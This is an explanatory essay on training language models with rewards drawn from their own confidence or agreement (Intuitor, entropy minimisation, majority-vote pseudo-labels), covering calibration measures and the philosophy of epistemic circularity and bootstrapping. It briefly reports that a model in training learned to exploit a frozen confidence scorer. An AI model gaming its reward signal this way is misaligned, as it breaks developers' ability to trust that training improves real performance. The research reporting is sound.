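# Is it legitimate for a system to learn from its own confidence?

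## What does it mean for a system to learn from its own confidence?

Developers usually improve a language model's reasoning by comparing its answers with correct ones. Label-free training instead computes a reward from the model's own outputs. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 7,500 mathematics problems and had it write seven solutions to each. They scored each solution by the model's confidence, measured as how far its word-by-word predictions were from an even spread over its whole vocabulary. Training then made high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without checking whether they were correct.

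Suppose that the seven solutions to one problem disagree, and that the one with the highest score ends in 36. After training, the model will probably answer 36 more often and with a higher score, whether or not 36 is correct, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Training therefore helps on this problem only if the model's high-scoring solutions were already right more often than its low-scoring ones. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find that every method that takes its reward from the model itself relies on a version of this assumption.

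### Where the confidence comes from

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate step then picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line of length one. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, and whichever token the dart hits is added to the text. The program then repeats the calculation with the longer text. This procedure is called sampling, and a setting called temperature enlarges the big pieces of the line or makes the pieces more equal before each throw.

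Because tokens are sampled randomly, one model can produce seven different solutions to the same problem. This randomness also allows two ways of measuring confidence. One is to read the probabilities directly and count a solution as confident if a few tokens dominated at nearly every step. The other is to sample many answers and count how often they agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement was a fair sign that the model lacked the information. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so a vote among those ten samples would have chosen a wrong answer.

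The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a program adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. As Aboulalaâ points out, a model can be well calibrated about which token comes next and still give a high probability to a false statement, because the statement is a plausible continuation. Confidence may still correlate with correctness. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models show lower confidence on difficult or unfamiliar problems, but this is an observed pattern that can hold for one model or kind of problem and fail for another.

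Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave one of their base models a set of school-level word problems in chat form, it tended to produce repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of them. After label-free training it solved 71%. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form, so the starting model matters when interpreting such results. Developers normally teach that form by training the base model further on examples of good answers, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. They often add preference tuning, in which a second model trained on human judgements supplies the score. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the examples as teaching a model form and the preferences as teaching it taste.

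### Rewards that need an answer key

Most developers now add reinforcement learning to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to raise its expected reward. A language model's actions are the tokens it produces, and the reward usually comes when the answer is complete. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it with a fixed check, giving 1 if the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

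One widely used algorithm for training a model on such a reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose two of seven solutions to a problem match the answer key. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 2/7, from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives about +1.58 for each correct solution and −0.63 for each wrong one. GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable in their contexts and those of the wrong solutions less probable. If all seven solutions are right, or all seven are wrong, each gets a value of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

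The method has worked very well. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports that this model scored 71.0% on the 2024 problems of a hard mathematics competition, compared with 39.2% for the company's earlier DeepSeek-V3. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for choosing verifiable rewards. A program could check every answer, so the developers never had to train a separate judge whose errors might overwhelm the training signal.

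Zhao and colleagues kept GRPO and changed only the reward, using the confidence score instead of a comparison with the answer key. Other researchers still reward a solution for matching a reference answer, but they replace the answer key with a pseudo-label, the most frequent answer among the model's samples. *SpeCal* (2026) treats this majority vote as the representative case of training on unlabelled questions.

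### Why leave the correct answers out?

Producing answers to train on costs money. In mathematics, as Zhao and colleagues note, experts have to write the solutions, and in programming someone has to build thorough tests and an environment to run them in. Many tasks have no short answer to check. For some of these, developers have begun to use written grading criteria that a second model applies. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a model judge supplied the reward for four of the five training sets, but experts still had to build the tasks. Questions without answers are far easier to collect. He and colleagues compare the hope behind label-free training to the history of pretraining, which advanced by using huge amounts of unlabelled text.

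Correct answers can also be missing when a model is in use. It may be given a kind of question that its developers did not prepare it for. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, train models directly on such unlabelled questions.

The most ambitious motive is to keep training models once they surpass people. If a model knows more than the available experts in some field, they can no longer write a dependable answer key, whatever the budget. Both Zhao and colleagues and He and colleagues give this as a reason for their work. Success would also be hardest to recognise in this situation. Researchers can now tell whether label-free training helped or harmed a model by testing it afterwards on problems whose answers they know. They can't run that test where nobody knows the answers, so they have to rely on findings from school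 and competition mathematics carrying over to quite different questions.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster: among all the days for which the forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30%. For a model that answers questions, perfect calibration means that

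$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value of $c$. The following invented forecasts each cover 100 answers.

| Forecasts | Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 points |
| Varied | 60% | 30 | 18 | 0 points |
| Varied | 30% | 20 | 8 | 10 points |
| Always 66% | 66% | 100 | 66 | 0 points |
| Always 98% | 98% | 100 | 74 | 24 points |

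Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The varied forecasts have an ECE of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model that always gives 66% has an ECE of zero, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

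The Brier score reveals that weakness. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The varied forecasts score 0.207 and the constant 66% scores 0.224, so the varied forecasts do better because they carry some information, even though they are slightly miscalibrated.

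The model that always gives 98% has the most right answers in the table, 74, and the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.250. Real training can push a model in this direction. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with verifiable rewards and tested it on competition problems. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only over-confidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They used this narrower measure because ordinary ECE can fall even when confidence becomes no more informative, as it does when a model keeps giving 98% while its accuracy rises from 66% to 74%.

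This happened even though the reward was based on correct answers, so over-confidence is not unique to label-free training. A reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer gives no credit for doubt. A model that puts all its probability on one correct solution gets the maximum reward, and it can continue to concentrate its probability this way on new problems where the solution it favours is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point to the same change in OpenAI's GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards.

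Accuracy and calibration can also improve together, even without labels. Zhang and colleagues had models write down a confidence after each answer and gave a separate reward for how close it was to the share of samples that gave the same answer. On one set of competition problems, the model Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59% to 78% while its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.091. The reward still depends on agreement between samples, so the method can teach calibrated confidence only where agreement is a decent guide to the truth.

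### Three meanings of "legitimate"

People who ask whether a model can legitimately learn from its own confidence may only want to know whether doing so makes its answers more accurate. Experiments can settle that for a given model and test. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same model trained with an answer key reached 63.6%.

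A philosopher is more likely to ask whether the system has better grounds for its answers afterwards. Suppose a model wavered between 36 and 40 and now always answers 36, though it has received no outside information about that problem. A pupil who became certain of 36 by repeating it would have no better reason to believe it than before, even if 36 happened to be right. Yet a pupil with sound but erratic instincts who learned to follow them consistently does seem to have gained something. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, can count that as better justification. Philosophers who want a reason that the believer can point to will hesitate, and a rise in test scores does not settle the disagreement.

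A more practical concern for users is whether they may treat the new confidence as evidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that route answers according to their confidence, so a confidently wrong answer passes the filter meant to catch it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from a reward based only on low uncertainty, but warns that using such a method in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous, because models can be confidently wrong.

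A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. Ma and colleagues' model became more accurate while its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. A developer can also make a system's confidence usable as evidence without changing any of its answers. If the developer checks a few hundred answers against a key and finds that those given at 98% confidence are right 74% of the time, they can tell users to read 98% as 74%.

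## How is confidence turned into a training reward?

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. Each training step covers 128 problems, so one pass through all 7,500 takes about 59 steps. Most other label-free methods also sample several solutions, score them and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. They differ mainly in how they compute the score.

### How Intuitor scores a solution

Self-certainty is the distance between the model's next-token distribution and a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely, averaged over all positions in a solution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a solution $o$ to a question $q$,

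$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\bigl(|V|\, p_i(j)\bigr)$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, given the question and the solution so far.

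If a model with a four-token vocabulary assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, multiplying each by four gives 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The natural logarithms are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92, and their average is −0.43. Self-certainty at this position is the negative of that average, 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08 nats, and a uniform distribution gives zero.

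The most likely token supplies only one of the four terms in this average, and in a real vocabulary only one in tens of thousands, so self-certainty depends mostly on how close the other tokens' probabilities are to zero. It can therefore be higher when the model is split evenly between two tokens than when it has a clear favourite. If two tokens have a probability of 0.49 each and the other two have 0.01 each, self-certainty is 1.27 nats. If one token has 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, it is only 0.90 nats.

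*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced the measure for a different purpose, choosing the best of several finished solutions. In its tests, correct solutions had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Perplexity, a common measure that uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, separated them less clearly and often favoured responses that contained no answer. But on mathematics problems with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain solution was less accurate than taking the most frequent answer. Kang and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods, counting votes for each answer and giving more votes to the more self-certain solutions.

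Intuitor trains a model with self-certainty as the only reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes the measure stays useful as the model changes. Scores used only to select among finished solutions have no effect on how those solutions were written. In training, the model moves towards whatever scores well, so a correlation that held at the start may not last.

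### From scores to a changed model

Suppose a group has four solutions with scores of 18, 20, 21 and 25. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is about 2.55. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives values, called advantages, of about −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Training makes the last solution more likely and the first two less likely.

Scores of 20.97, 20.99, 21.00 and 21.04 would give the same advantages. A tiny difference in confidence can therefore change the model as much as a large one, and the overall level of confidence on a problem does not affect the advantages. This matters most on problems that the model cannot solve. If all seven solutions in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from them when they are graded with an answer key, but Intuitor gives a positive advantage to the one with the highest self-certainty, and training makes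 that solution more likely.

Training then increases the same quantity as in ordinary GRPO. For token $t$ of solution $i$, it is

$$J_{i,t} = \min\bigl(c_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The program averages this over the tokens of each solution and then over the solutions. $A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$. The ratio $c_{i,t}$ compares the probability of a token under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote the solution. If the advantage is positive, raising this ratio raises $J_{i,t}$, but only up to $1+\varepsilon$, so there is little to gain from changing any token's probability drastically in a single update. All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so if a confident solution contains a mistaken step, training makes that step more likely along with the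 rest.

The last term penalizes drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its weight $\beta$ is small, 0.005 by default, but it is the only part of the formula that keeps the model near its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty, results on mathematics changed little, but accuracy on a set of programming problems fell from 15.3% to 8.1%.

The formula uses self-certainty only to weight solutions the model has already written. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the parameters to increase self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They found that the scores have to come from the current model, because a model in training soon learned to exploit a frozen scorer.

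### Entropy and its history

Entropy is the more familiar measure of uncertainty. At one position it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p(j)\log p(j)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use negative entropy as the only reward in a method called EM-RL. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* does the same under the name RENT, averaging the entropy over all the tokens of a solution.

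Entropy and self-certainty both measure distance from a uniform distribution, but they can disagree because entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. The clear favourite at 0.85 has an entropy of 0.59 nats and the even split has 0.79, so the clear favourite gets a higher reward than the even split under entropy but a lower one under self-certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* describes Intuitor as "mode-seeking", which usually means drawn to a single peak, and RENT as "mode-covering", though in this example the labels would fit better the other way round.

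Neither measure depends directly on which token the model wrote. If sampling picks an improbable token, the score at that position stays the same, and the solution's overall score falls only if later predictions become less certain. In a worked example from Kang and colleagues, a mistake in the first step of solving a quadratic equation lowered self-certainty in the later steps, although those steps contained no new errors. Confidence may track accuracy better in some parts of a solution than in others. In the RENT experiments, entropy near the end, especially in the final answer, correlated best with accuracy, and entropy in the early tokens correlated very little.

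A developer can also lower entropy without treating it as a reward. Agarwal and colleagues' EM-FT trains the model directly to make more peaked predictions on text it has written, and their EM-INF adjusts the predictions as the model answers, without changing its parameters. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) combines the reward and direct approaches in one formula. One part makes low-entropy solutions more likely, and the other makes the predictions within each solution more peaked. RENT and Intuitor use only the part that changes which solutions are likely.

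The idea is older than today's language models. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Grandvalet and Bengio showed in 2004 that a classifier can become more accurate if training also lowers the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled data. The reasoning, according to He and colleagues, rests on the assumption that the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few examples, so a classifier that is unsure about many examples has probably drawn it in the wrong place. In 2013 Lee trained classifiers on pseudo-labels, which are their own confident predictions treated as correct. Tent, a method from 2020, lowers the entropy of an image classifier's predictions while it is in use, to adapt it to images unlike those it was trained on. The argument about boundaries doesn't obviously carry over to mathematical solutions, and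 Zhao and colleagues rely instead on the observed link between confidence and correctness.

### The probability of a whole solution

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, start from majority voting and ask what it rewards. Their answer is that it rewards a model for producing the same output repeatedly. They therefore maximise the probability that two independently sampled solutions $y$ to a question $x$ are identical:

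$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

If a model could write only three solutions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $F$ would be $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. $F$ reaches 1 when the model always writes the same solution. The resulting method, RLSC, samples 16 solutions per question and weights each by its probability under the model that wrote it. That probability is the product of the solution's token probabilities.

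Unlike a vote, which counts final answers, $F$ counts entire texts, so two solutions that both arrive at 36 in different words are treated as a disagreement.

The product also shrinks quickly with length. A solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027. A solution of 200 tokens with the same confidence at every step gets a weight almost 38,000 times smaller. Li and colleagues found that training works better if they add a constant such as 0.1 to every weight. For solutions this long, though, the constant is thousands of times larger than the probability, so all the weights become nearly equal and the confidence weighting probably contributes little.

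The reward can also be the logarithm of the probability divided by the number of tokens. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this division to a reward from Agarwal and colleagues. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that training on this reward, on token entropy or on self-certainty lowers the average entropy of the model's predictions. The formulas can rank individual solutions differently, but over many updates they all make the model's output less varied.

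### Rewards from agreement

He and colleagues distinguish these certainty-based rewards from ensemble-based rewards, which depend on agreement among several solutions. The simplest ensemble-based reward is the majority-vote reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 solutions to a question and use the most frequent final answer as a pseudo-label, even if it falls short of a majority. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. To save computation, they train on only 32 of the 64 solutions.

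EMPO, a method from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, groups sampled solutions whose answers have the same meaning. Each solution's reward is its group's share of the samples, so less popular answers still get partial credit. In mathematics, simple text-matching rules are enough to form the groups. For answers in ordinary prose, a small language model can judge whether two answers imply each other. This adds outside information about which phrasings are equivalent, but not about which answer is correct.

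Suppose that seven solutions give the answers 36, 36, 36, 40, 40, 12 and 7. The two methods then produce these rewards and advantages:

| Answer | Solutions | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 1 | +1.15 | 3/7 | +1.03 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | −0.87 | 2/7 | −0.17 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.87 | 1/7 | −1.37 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.87 | 1/7 | −1.37 |

The majority vote pushes 40 down as hard as the answers that appeared only once, although changing a single solution could have put 40 level with 36 or ahead of it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the vote for reducing dozens of solutions to one answer and discarding everything else about their distribution. EMPO keeps more of this information. Its average reward in the example, 15/49, is the probability that two solutions drawn with replacement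 from the seven have the same answer. This is Li and colleagues' $F$ with meanings in place of exact texts, and it seems closer to what they set out to capture.

EMPO also skips questions whose answers vary too much or too little. It measures this variation by the entropy of the shares, which is 1.28 nats in the example and would be 1.95 if all seven answers differed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues consider the answers too unreliable to learn from if the entropy is above an upper limit. If it is below a lower limit, the model's answers already largely agree, and more training could make it over-confident. Intuitor does not filter questions this way.

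Using more samples makes a vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between errors caused by drawing too few samples and errors that remain because the model's most probable answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a vote of seven picks the wrong answer about 29% of the time, and a vote of 64 only about 5%. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote of seven is wrong about 71% of the time and a vote of 64 about 95%. The paper's method deals only with the error from small samples, because detecting that a model's most probable answer is wrong generally requires outside information.

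### Certainty and agreement compared

In the following table, $T$ is the number of tokens in a solution, $p_t$ is the distribution at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token written there. $G$ is the number of solutions sampled, and $n$ is the number of those whose answers mean the same as this solution's.

| Method | Reward for a solution | What counts as confidence | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
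| Intuitor | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Very low probabilities for most tokens | Whether other solutions agree |
| EM-RL, RENT | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Probability concentrated on few tokens | Whether other solutions agree |
| RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | High probability of this exact text | Other texts with the same answer |
| TTRL | 1 if the answer wins the vote, otherwise 0 | Having the most frequent answer | The reasoning and the margin of the vote |
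| EMPO | $n/G$ | A large share of the samples | The reasoning and the token probabilities |

Certainty-based and agreement-based rewards can disagree completely. If a model writes seven fluent solutions, with high certainty at almost every token, but arrives at seven different answers, only the certainty-based reward would be high. The agreement-based reward would be the high one if the model reached 36 by seven different routes with many uncertain steps on each. Agreement between different routes seems to be better evidence that an answer is right, because a slip on one route is unlikely to produce the same number on another. That advantage disappears when the model makes the same mistake every time, as DeepSeek-V3 may do when it counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

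The choice also depends on the task. Agreement requires answers that a program can extract and compare, so a majority vote can't score an essay. Self-certainty and entropy can be computed for any text. They can also favour one of two solutions with the same answer, which might help if the more certain solution is also better reasoned.

Lu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They found that averaging certainty over a whole solution can hide differences between its more and less certain parts. Their program sorts the certainty scores of a solution's tokens from highest to lowest, divides the ranking into overlapping or separate windows, and compares each window with the corresponding window of every other solution to the same question. One solution beats another if it scores higher in enough windows, and by default it gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others.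 Because the votes are comparisons of certainty, the program doesn't need to extract a final answer.

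## What is wrong with a source that vouches for itself?

All the rewards described so far come from the same model that they train. Philosophers have long studied the general situation, in which the only evidence for a source's reliability comes from that source. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove reason trustworthy was as ridiculous as trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, the man would say yes whether or not he was honest. Most philosophers share Reid's sense that something is wrong here, but they disagree about what.

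### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

The standard example comes from a paper that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no evidence that it works and none that it doesn't. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. She simply believes whatever the gauge shows. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, sets out her reasoning in six lines, taken from a later paper by Vogel. On a day when the needle points to F, it goes roughly like this:

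1. The tank is full. (Roxanne gets this from the gauge.)
2. The gauge reads F. (She sees the needle.)
3. The gauge reads F and the tank is full. (This combines lines 1 and 2.)
4. The gauge reads accurately today. (This follows from line 3.)
5. She repeats the procedure on many other days, with other readings.
6. The gauge is reliable. (She generalises from its perfect record.)

Vogel used this case to argue that reliabilism is false. A reliabilist seems to have to accept every line, because a reliable process produced each belief. Roxanne's belief about the tank comes from a gauge that works, and her belief about the needle comes from good eyesight. Lines 3 and 4 are simple deductions, and generalising from a long record is normally reliable. So reliabilism seems to imply that Roxanne is justified in believing her gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank with a dipstick.

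This kind of reasoning is called bootstrapping. Roxanne compares each reading with a belief she copied from the same reading, so the two always match. A gauge whose needle moved at random would have produced the same perfect record.

The problem arises even when one day is enough to generalise from. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes a version in which Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She believes that the tank is full because the gauge reads F, deduces that the gauge is right today, and concludes that it is always right.

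### Raymond and the stranger

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) compares Roxanne with Raymond, who is visiting an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets a stranger and has no idea which type he is. He asks, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him.

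Barnett calls this self-verification, because the stranger testifies directly to his own reliability. Roxanne's gauge gives information only about fuel, and she has to work out its reliability from that. If Raymond begins by thinking the three types equally likely, the stranger's answer should change his view as follows:

| Type | Before asking | Chance of answering yes | After a yes | After a no |
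|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 33% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Knave | 33% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Fool | 33% | 50% | 20% | 100% |

A knave also says yes, because the correct answer would be no. The answer therefore makes it less likely that the stranger is a fool, but it can't separate knights from knaves. Raymond has no good reason to believe he has met a knight, and he should still expect only half of the stranger's other answers to be right.

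If Raymond knew that there were no knaves, he would learn a little more from the answer. If he thought the stranger was equally likely to be a knight or a fool, a yes should raise his confidence that the stranger is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3. The question is a real test, though a weak one, because a fool says no half the time, which reveals that he isn't a knight. Roxanne's procedure can't produce an unfavourable result. Barnett concludes that self-verification sometimes gives a person reason to raise their confidence in a source, and that bootstrapping never does.

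### An argument that any source could pass

William Alston called the wider problem epistemic circularity. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs, check each one, and count how many are true. Suppose one person in the sample believed that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The investigator can go and look, ask another observer, or install a camera, but then somebody has to listen to the observer or look at the photographs. Every way of checking relies on perception at some point.

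This track-record argument is circular in that a person must already rely on perception in practice to accept its premises. It is not logically circular, because the conclusion that perception is reliable is not one of the premises, which are only about particular beliefs and particular birds and trees. Alston held that the reliance on perception does not by itself prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion, provided that people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first having justification for thinking perception reliable.

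Alston still thought that such arguments failed to give people what they wanted. In a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in the same way. The gazer sees rain in the ball, believes that it will rain, and records a success. If crystal balls were reliable, the gazer's premises would be justified and the argument would work. But someone who asks whether a source is reliable wants to tell good sources from bad ones, and learning that a source can prove its reliability if it is reliable does not help with that. Alston called such an answer "a stone instead of bread". *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) shows that he was still making the same complaint in 2006.

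Alston's point explains why an open-minded inquirer should be unimpressed by Roxanne's record, but it doesn't settle whether Roxanne herself has gained a justified belief. Her gauge is a good one, and on Alston's account that may be enough. One could say that her argument is sound but useless for persuading a doubter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody in the story doubts the gauge and Roxanne isn't trying to persuade anyone, yet her reasoning still looks bad. The complaint also fits Raymond less well, since his question helps separate knights from fools.

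### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that Vogel's objection to reliabilism applies to other theories too. He formulated a principle, KR, that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. Reliabilism rejects KR, but so do many other theories, such as the view that good evidence can give a person knowledge even if the person doesn't know that this kind of evidence is a reliable sign of the truth. Cohen claims that every theory that rejects KR lets people learn too easily that their sources are reliable, because they can use a source to collect facts and then use those facts to certify the source.

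Cohen's best-known example, retold in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017), does not depend on a long track record. Cohen is shopping for a red table for his son, who worries that the one they have found may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it. Each step seems acceptable, but the answer gives the son no reason to stop worrying, because a white table under red lights would also look red.

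KR may not be strict enough to rule out such reasoning. Coherentists hold that beliefs become knowledge together, once they fit into a sufficiently coherent system. A coherentist can accept KR and say that Roxanne comes to know the daily fuel levels and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, at the end of the ten days. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle has to require knowing that a source is reliable first, independently of anything learned from it.

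This stricter requirement is hard to meet. Roxanne can check the gauge with a dipstick, but she then needs to know that the dipstick is accurate and that her eyes are good, and she has a limited number of sources. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a familiar argument that such requirements make justified perceptual belief impossible. Melchior presents the choice as a trilemma. One can accept easy knowledge, accept scepticism, or give up closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, also knows the second. Without closure, Roxanne could know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads F, and still not know that today's reading is right.

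*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why, if a method really is legitimate, a person shouldn't be able to use it to certify its own legitimacy. Cohen's principle identifies the theories that permit bootstrapping, but a defender of one of those theories can still ask what is so bad about permitting it.

### Inquiries with nothing to lose

Titelbaum tries to answer that question with an old idea, that an investigation which can't undermine a claim can't support it either. He calls an inquiry that breaks this rule a no-lose investigation. Suppose a person knows at time $t_1$ that she will have investigated some claim $p$ by a particular later time $t_2$. The investigation is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

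1. At $t_1$ she has no justification for $p$.
2. At $t_1$ she knows that she will not have justification for "not $p$" at $t_2$.
3. At $t_1$ she knows that if $p$ is true, she will have justification for $p$ at $t_2$.

If $J$ means "has justification for" and $K$ means "knows", these are $\neg J_1 p$, $K_1(\neg J_2 \neg p)$ and $K_1(p \to J_2 p)$. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification will not allow all three to hold at once, except in a few special cases such as memory loss.

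His example is a king of England who has heard an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian nobles who know the facts are there to expose any disobedience. Giacomo talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. If the king could now justifiably believe the rumour, he would have gained his justification by ordering favourable evidence, knowing in advance that he would hear nothing to the contrary.

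Roxanne is in the same position if reliabilism is true and she knows it. She can predict that she will find a match every day. Under reliabilism, her conclusion is justified if the gauge is reliable, and if it isn't, she will never find out. For this to work, Titelbaum has to add that Roxanne's brother drives the car or adds fuel each day before she looks, so the pattern of readings gives her no evidence about whether the gauge works. Without him, a gauge that still read F after a week of driving would give her a reason to doubt it.

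Reliabilism permits such inquiries because it lets people have or lack justification without being able to tell. Titelbaum proves that a theory avoids them if it accepts closure and holds that people who lack justification are always in a position to know that they lack it. Suppose the king had no justification at the end of the evening and could tell. He knows that he would have had some if the rumour were true, so he could infer that it is false, which condition 2 rules out. So he must end up with justification whether or not the rumour is true. But he could have worked this out in advance, and knowing that one will have justification for a claim is already justification for it. He would then have had justification from the start, which condition 1 rules out.

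Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and raised a counterexample. The process by which people know that they are conscious can't produce any other answer, yet it surely gives them knowledge. Titelbaum replies that nobody can investigate whether they are conscious without already being justified in believing that they are, so condition 1 isn't met.

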